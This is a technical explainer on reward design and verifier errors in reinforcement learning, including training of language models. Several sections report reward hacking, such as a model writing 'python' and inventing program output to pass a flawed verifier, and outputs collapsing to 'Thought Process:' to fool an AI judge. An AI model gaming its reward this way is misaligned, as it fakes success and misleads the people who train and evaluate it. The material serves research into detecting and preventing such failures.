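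Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards the goal. It can go wrong in the same way as Knox's reward for every move towards the goal. Suppose the corridor robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for every move right, with γ = 0.9. Walking straight to cell 3 earns 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the return is

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 2.17

Shuttling between cells 0 and 1 earns 0.5 on every other move forever, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the robot now does better by never reaching the goal. Walking to cell 2 and then pacing between cells 1 and 2 earns even more, 2.87.

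Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

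F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A learner that moves to a state with a higher potential usually gains a bonus, and it pays the bonus back if it returns. To see that this leaves the best policies unchanged, consider a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The middle terms cancel, as they did when each reward was a change in utility, leaving

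shaped return = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the middle term vanishes. It also vanishes in a run that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it doesn't depend on the learner's actions. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, not only which policy is best.

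In the corridor, the potential could be the cell number divided by 3, with 0 for cell 3 because the run ends there:

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

On the direct route, the discounted bonuses are 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.54 = 0, so the return is still 0.81. Going from cell 0 to cell 1 and back earns 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, so the robot again gains nothing by shuttling. But it now gets a positive reward for each move right and a negative one for each move back, so it can learn something from its first few steps.

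Ng and colleagues also proved that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to check that they are.

Reward shaping can make a learner prefer the wrong outcome if final states have nonzero potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a choice between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to 0 solves the problem. Grześ points out that when a time limit cuts a run short, the state where it stops must also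 count as having zero potential in that run, even if it keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

The theorem places no other demands on Φ, but some potentials help much more than others. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, that gives potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three cells. Every correct move then has a total reward of 0, and moving left in cell 1 has an immediate reward of −0.17, so the robot wouldn't need to look ahead. A designer who knew these values would already know what to do, so in practice designers have to use a rough estimate. In a grid where moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time and each step had a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

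Designers can also apply the method to exploration. They often help a learner find its first reward by giving it a bonus for novelty, such as for visiting a state it has rarely seen, but the learner might then keep looking for novelty instead of doing the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid environments, this kept the learner from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

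### The best reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is of little use to a learner that can't find that policy. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead defined the optimal reward function for a particular learner as the one that produces the best behaviour, judged by a separate measure of fitness. In nature, fitness corresponds to reproductive success. On this view, animals enjoy eating because ancestors that enjoyed it left more offspring, although eating isn't itself a way of reproducing.

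For a designed system, the fitness measure is the designer's own objective. The problem is then to choose

R\* = the reward function R for which a learner guided by R scores highest on the designer's objective

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* observes that designers typically give the agent their own reward function. If the agent could always find the best policy, no other reward function would serve the designers better. Bratman, Singh and colleagues explain in *Strong Mitigation* that a different reward function can partly make up for an agent's limited computing resources.

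Suppose the corridor robot can look only one move ahead. Under the original reward, both moves look equally good in cells 0 and 1, so it chooses at random until it reaches cell 2, and its expected return is 0.58. With the bonus of 0.5 for every move right, it always moves right and earns 0.81, the maximum by the designer's measure. The same bonus would make a robot that looks far ahead shuttle back and forth forever.

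This makes shaped rewards fragile. A designer might tune a reward until a weak learner behaves well, then use it with a stronger learner that can find the loop. The reward then no longer serves its purpose. Potential-based bonuses don't carry this risk.

### Whose discount is it?

A robot that looks only one move ahead behaves as if the discount factor, γ, were 0. The discount factor can be part of the goal or a setting of the algorithm, and confusing the two changes what the system learns.

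In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the discount comes from someone's preferences, so it is part of the goal. For example, γ = 0.9 represents a delivery that loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. In the Atari work, discounting was a training tool, since the network trained on discounted rewards but the researchers judged it by its score in the game.

Suppose a reward of 1 is three moves away in one direction and a reward of 2 is eleven moves away in the other. With γ = 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.81 and the far one 0.70, so the robot should take the near one. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.98 and 1.81, so it should take the far one. If the designer cares only about total reward, training with γ = 0.9 teaches the robot the wrong choice even if the algorithm works perfectly.

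A low γ can still be useful because it gives less weight to distant events that may be unrelated to the present action, which makes credit assignment easier. But it can also make distant rewards negligible. At the start of the thousand-cell corridor, the discounted value of the reward at the far end is about 0.37 with γ = 0.999, but only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ with γ = 0.9. It therefore seems best to treat a training γ lower than the goal's as another proxy, and to check it against the results the designer wants.

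The choice of γ also matters for shaping, because the γ in the bonus has to match the learner's. If the designer computes the corridor bonuses with γ = 1 but the robot discounts by 0.9, the bonuses no longer cancel, and shuttling between cells 0 and 1 earns about 0.18.

### Treating means as ends

A reward function can also include unintended bonuses for progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins by distinguishing terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she enjoys them more or because she dislikes them but wants to be healthy. If her reason is health and an assistant assumes it is enjoyment, the assistant will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

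In their formal model, r is the true reward for being in a state and V\* is the state's value under the best policy. Runs never end and nothing is discounted, so policies are compared by average reward per step, and V\* measures how much extra reward an agent can expect in total from starting in that state. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

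(1 − β)r + βV\*

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

The paper then describes an environment with three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large value M at the terminal goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can either stay or move to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

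With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages a reward of 0.97 per step. The instrumental goal has a negative reward, but it is one step from a reward of 100, so its value is 97 higher than that of the common state. The terminal goal's value is 99 higher. With β = 0.03, the proxy reward is about 1.9 at the instrumental goal and 100 at the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal therefore collects a proxy reward of 1.9 at every step, while one that keeps moving on averages only 1.0, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The worst policy under the true reward thus scores highest under the proxy, and this happens once β is just over 0.02.

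Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they identify two features that produce the result. High-reward states are hard to revisit, and some state with high value and poor reward is easy to stay in or return to.

They also show that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this kind of proxy. The method assumes that people choose between two short clips of behaviour by comparing the rewards in each, according to the Bradley-Terry model. But people also care about where each clip leaves the agent. When the clips are single moves from the same state, people tend to choose the move that leads to a more valuable state, and the method treats that preference as a reward for being there. With unlimited data,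 the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

Something like this happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The game fits the two conditions well, since completing the level ends the game, while nothing limits how long the agent can stay on the ladder.

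The other applications are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that getting a patient to resist an urge for a minute is good. A cured patient leaves and provides no more proxy reward, so the therapist might keep repeating one-minute exercises instead of building up to longer ones. A system whose goal is to shut down might earn proxy reward for steps towards shutting down, and stay on to collect more. Marklund and colleagues concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to match their formula exactly, and leave a more general theorem to future work. Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, use chess as a contrast because its goals are clear enough to write down.

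The value function that causes this problem also makes an ideal potential. An agent rewarded with the value of its state receives that value at every step it stays there, whereas a potential adds the value once, when the agent arrives, and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With the potential, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets a bonus of V\* − V\* = 0 and is left with its true reward of −1.

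This protection holds only if the whole calculation is right. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and others on the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using this function as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated it. One possible reason is that a small positive error somewhere on a loop can let an agent keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever.

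### Rewarding steps or final answers

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. They can use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, or a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain when a verifier is available, but they are sparse and do not show which step caused a success or failure.

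Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO and groups of five answers. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for answers that were much too long. They also tried weighted mixtures, and tested each version on 1,319 problems:

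| Reward in training | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Process only | 63.73% |

Surprisingly, the model gave more correct final answers when the reward ignored them. There are enough test problems that chance in the test is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. But there is only one figure for each reward, so it is hard to say how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. This makes the dip at 10% process particularly hard to interpret.

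The process reward also contained more information, because it used a worked solution to each problem, while the outcome reward used only the final answer. It probably helped more with sparsity than with credit assignment, because it combined the step scores into one number for the whole response. If five responses all reach wrong answers, they get the same outcome reward and GRPO learns nothing from them, but their process rewards may differ because some contain a larger share of correct steps.

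The effect on the reasoning itself was less encouraging. According to the paper's abstract, process rewards led to more valid steps and to solutions closer to the reference length, but its results table suggests the opposite. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training and 60% for the mixture with 90% process. The process-only solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a reward for matching individual calculations is a poor measure of whether they fit together.

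Most problems don't come with a reference solution, so developers usually train another model to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can be biased, badly calibrated or open to reward hacking, whereas an outcome reward is hard to exploit if its verifier is trustworthy.

An alternative is to score each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer. A step that raises a model's chance of success from 20% to 60% scores 0.4, and a later mistake that lowers it to 5% scores −0.55. These scores are potential-based bonuses, with the chance of success as the potential, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps that make no progress. If each step were instead scored by the chance of success itself, such as 0.6, adding steps would raise the total, which is the same problem as the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

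*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that methods of this kind estimate the chance of success by restarting from the same point many times and counting successes. This is easy for a language model with a half-finished answer, but a robot that drops and breaks a cup can't restore it to try again.

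## When does a noisy reward still point to the same objective?

Noise in a reward leaves the objective unchanged if it averages to zero whatever the learner does. A verifier that makes random mistakes also keeps policies in the right order, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In both cases, the noise mainly slows learning. But if the mistakes depend on something the learner can control, such as a word in its answer, the reward defines a different objective, and the learner may get better at that one instead.

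### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose the learner receives r + ε at each step, where ε is random and has a mean of 0 for every action in every state. The expected return J(π) is a sum of expected rewards, so the noise does not change J(π) for any policy.

Learning from a noisy reward takes longer, even when the objective is the same. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1, button B gives 0, and a faulty display shifts each reward up or down by 3 with equal probability. To estimate the difference between the buttons with a standard error of 0.5, a learner that averages its rewards needs 72 presses of each. If the shift were 6, the learner would need four times as many.

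Noise that averages to zero preserves the objective only if the algorithm uses the rewards unchanged. Mnih and colleagues trained their Atari player on the sign of each reward. With the faulty display, button A shows 4 or −2 and button B shows 3 or −3, equally often, so A has the higher average. If only the signs are kept, both buttons give 1 or −1 equally often, and their averages are the same.

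### A verifier with two error rates

A verifier's mistakes can't average to zero for each answer, because a right answer can only lose reward and a wrong one can only gain it. Let r\* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a right one. If its errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, the expected reward is 1 − ρ− for a right answer and ρ+ for a wrong one. A single formula covers both:

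E[reward] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r\*

A policy's average reward follows the same formula, with its accuracy in place of r\*. Suppose ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. A policy with accuracy 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52, and one with accuracy 0.5 gets 0.45. The more accurate policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07.

Statisticians call the factor 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, here labelled k, Youden's index. If k is 0, as with a verifier that tosses a coin, every policy gets the same average reward, so training can't use the reward to tell better policies from worse ones. If k is negative, the reward ranks policies in reverse order of accuracy. With error rates of 0.6 and 0.7, k is −0.3. The more accurate of the two policies then gets 0.42 and the less accurate one gets 0.45, so training would favour the less accurate one.

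In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed when such noise slows GRPO-style training and when it reverses it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*, report that the analysis predicts a policy will learn at a rate scaled by k when k is positive, drift when k is 0 and collapse when k is negative. Experiments on code generation agreed, but false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same k. With k = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

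GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may be one reason. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples very large groups. With a false-negative rate of 0.3 and no false positives, the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is 84% of what it would be without noise. It falls to 15% if the false-positive rate is 0.3 instead, because the wrongly accepted answers greatly increase the standard deviation.

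A positive k doesn't guarantee the same final policy if training includes a KL penalty. In the earlier example with two answers and β = 1, the best policy gave the right answer a probability of 0.73. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, and the best policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.67. Lowering β to 0.7 would bring the probability back to 0.73, but longer training wouldn't.

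### How much random error models tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. The model wrote four answers to each problem. For a randomly chosen share p of the problems, the researchers flipped all four rewards, so that right answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. Both error rates are therefore p on average, so k = 1 − 2p.

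On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 40% of the training problems (k = 0.2), it still peaked at 72.02%. Training failed at 50%, where k = 0. Peak scores make an unstable run look better than scores taken at a fixed stopping point would.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse, with accuracy falling to 0 when 30% of problems were flipped, although k was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability before training. The formula gives the average direction of the updates, but a real run has a limited number of noisy updates, and training may fail if the model rarely produces good answers.

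The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates of up to 15% lowered performance by no more than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This could be because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal rewards, and flipping all the rewards keeps them equal. If the verifier instead rejects one answer in a group of eight correct ones, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the model learns to avoid it. Lv and colleagues, however, expected flips of single answers to do little harm, so they flipped the rewards for whole problems.

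Lv and colleagues suspected that their model could tolerate so many flips because even wrong answers contained useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 stock phrases it used, such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then got worse because it kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. So a reward can be useful early in training even if maximising it would eventually ruin the policy. The result also suggests the model could already do much of the mathematics before training began.

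### Errors the learner can control

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to any answer that is right or contains the word "python", and 0 to any other answer. This reward function is well defined, but it specifies a different goal from answering correctly. A policy that is right 90% of the time and never uses the word gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that always uses the word gets 1, whether or not any of its answers are right.

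A test before training might not reveal the problem. If 5% of the model's wrong answers contain the word at first, then ρ+ = 0.05 and k = 0.95, which looks excellent. Once the model always uses the word, ρ+ is 1 and k is 0. The error rates depend on both the verifier and the policy, so they can change as training changes the policy.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the particular question or answer. Systematic false negatives are often less harmful than systematic false positives. If a verifier rejects right answers written in a certain format, a policy can get full reward only by being right and avoiding that format, so a policy with the highest possible reward is still accurate. If a verifier accepts any answer that contains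 a certain keyword, a policy can get full reward without being accurate.

The same problem can arise without a verifier. Suppose the sensor in cell 1 of the corridor jams and reports a reward of 1 whenever the robot enters, although the true reward is still 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct route to cell 3 has an observed return of 1.81, while moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever has an observed return of 5.26 and a true return of 0. More experience doesn't help, because the robot's observations are the same as if entering cell 1 really gave a reward of 1. It would need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

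Gupta and Joshi cite *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, for the finding that corrupting the reward in a few states can make a learner do almost as badly as possible.

### Experiments with keyword triggers

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a computer can always check the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. Every run used a verifier with a different deliberate flaw. They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems with a perfect verifier, sampling 16 answers to each:

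| Verifier in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
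| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly had little effect, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. With "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled well below the clean result. With "python", Qwen ended at 0.6%, far worse than before training. The same pattern appeared across three random seeds in the main runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

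The two keywords led to such different results because each was associated with a different way of answering. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly!" usually went on to solve the problem correctly. A model that learned to write "python" produced a short program and then made up its output, since it had no way to run the code. The verifier accepted the made-up numbers, so training reinforced them.

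To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage that each answer would get from a perfect verifier. If answers containing the phrase are better than average, C(t) is positive. The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

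| Trigger | Share of answers before training | C(t) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the model used "Let me verify" half as often. It learned to solve the problems before that phrase became common, and then stopped using it. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering.

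The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training would go. When the researchers narrowed its tolerance to accept near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at first, but training went worse. A plausible reason is that accepting near misses on only one side, unlike accepting them on both, favours guessing in that direction. The starting model also matters, since the flaw had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training.

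When the keyword "python" triggered the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the result was close to clean training. Accuracy then increases the reward, because an accurate policy gets 1 while a policy that relies on the keyword averages 0.8 or 0.5.

False negatives were much less damaging, even when a verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector didn't recognize as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. Egashira and colleagues note that the result would differ if a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, because the model could not earn any reward there.

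These results come from one arithmetic task with artificial verifier flaws. Real verifiers may have several flaws at once, and some may be hard for a model to find.

### What real verifiers get wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key lists "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that when such checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers, and as few as 35% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Correcting these false negatives raised a trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46, which suggests that such errors do more than slow learning.

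Unit tests, which check a program by running it on examples, tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that the tests supplied with MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model apparently did not learn to produce them.

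Language models that act as judges can be much easier to exploit. Some accept an answer that is only a colon. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. A more accurate judge isn't always safer in training. In another surveyed study, a fine-tuned judge that wrote out its reasoning was exploitable, but one that only classified answers was not.

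Wrong answer keys can be harder to average away than random flips when they reward mistakes that the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang, whose study is also in the survey, replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

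If a coin toss decides each reward, both error rates are 0.5 and k is 0, so the model should learn nothing from training. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Their first version also reported a gain of 24.1 points from incorrect labels, which should have made the model worse. The exact gains depend on the set-up. A co-author's Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing.

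Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of PPO and GRPO that limits each update. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops increasing it once the ratio reaches 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but only from 0.05 to 0.06. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions, and training with random rewards raised this to over 90%. Its solutions were more often right when they included code. In the arithmetic experiment, rewarding a similar habit led to collapse, so the habit isn't useful in itself.

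*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that Qwen can't have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The paper also found that some Qwen models do much worse with the official chat template, the standard formatting around each question, so their accuracy before training may have been underestimated, and part of the gain may come from learning to handle the format.

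*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination alone can't explain the results, because random rewards also helped on some non-mathematical tasks that the models were already good at. It attributes these gains to how well a model's existing abilities match the task. Correct rewards still gave the largest gains throughout.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They calculate a limit on clipping's direct effect under random rewards and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a learning signal. Instead, clipping makes the model's output less varied. Less varied output can be much more accurate. When Egashira and colleagues sampled less randomly from the untrained Qwen model in the arithmetic experiment, its accuracy rose from 20.6% at the usual setting to 53.3%. But Chen and colleagues found that reduced variety alone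 doesn't guarantee better performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, contrary to some of the earlier results. They cite Oertell and others, who found no consistent gains and attributed the reported ones to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

A more recent experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the prompt draws out behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

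These explanations are partly compatible, and the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Because a random reward can raise scores, a rising score is weak evidence that a reward points to the right objective, at least when the model has strong habits and the test is old. Shao and colleagues recommend testing training methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards for comparison.

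### Correcting for errors

If the error rates are known, a designer can undo the formula for expected reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, k is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction adds variance when k is small. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, k is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4.

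This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues describe its effect as essentially a change in learning rate, which makes sense because random errors with a positive k don't change the order of policies.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It multiplies the score function by ρ− for an accepted answer and by ρ− − 1 for a rejected one. If ρ− = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer is then accepted with probability 0.8, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If a wrong answer is accepted with probability 0.1, its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The average update therefore moves the policy away from wrong answers, which is the same direction as towards right ones because the probabilities must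 add up to 1. To estimate ρ− during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues also tried them on errors that break this assumption. When the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, they report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when given the true error rates. The survey found no test of either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

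Other methods improve the verifier or the data. Where the table names no study, the results come from Gupta and Joshi's survey:

| Method | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks rejected answers | Natural false negatives | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
| Extra reward for stock phrases (Lv and colleagues) | Mistakes of a 65%-accurate reward model | Gap to an 85%-accurate reward model fell from 25% to 8% |
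| Repairing the 18 leakiest sets of tests | Natural false positives in code | About half of the false positives removed |
| Training a judge on phrases that fool it | False positives that the policy had found | All eight collapses prevented, but new phrases still fooled it 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Alternating with a perfect verifier (Egashira and colleagues) | Near misses and keywords | Stalled runs recovered with one perfect check every 10 steps, but "python" needed one every 2 |

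In most of the alternating runs, the model kept using the trigger. Once every answer contained it, the flawed verifier gave them all a reward of 1, so only the steps with the perfect verifier changed the model. Alternating verifiers works only where a perfect verifier exists, and a designer who could use one at every step would not need the flawed one.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, the family in which random rewards can raise scores. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

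## How does maximising a written reward defeat the purpose behind it?

A learner can maximise a reward exactly as the designer wrote it and still do badly by the designer's standards. In an early case from 2016, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This can happen whenever a reward measures something that usually but not always accompanies what the designer wants. In theory, nearly every imperfect reward allows such failures. The harm depends on how far the learner moves from familiar behaviour and whether anyone notices in time to correct the reward.

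### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which would express the intended objective exactly. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A change that leaves either return the same doesn't count, so a proxy can ignore some differences between policies and still be unhackable.

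Suppose a robot can clean an attic and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the written reward mentions only the attic. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has four policies:

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

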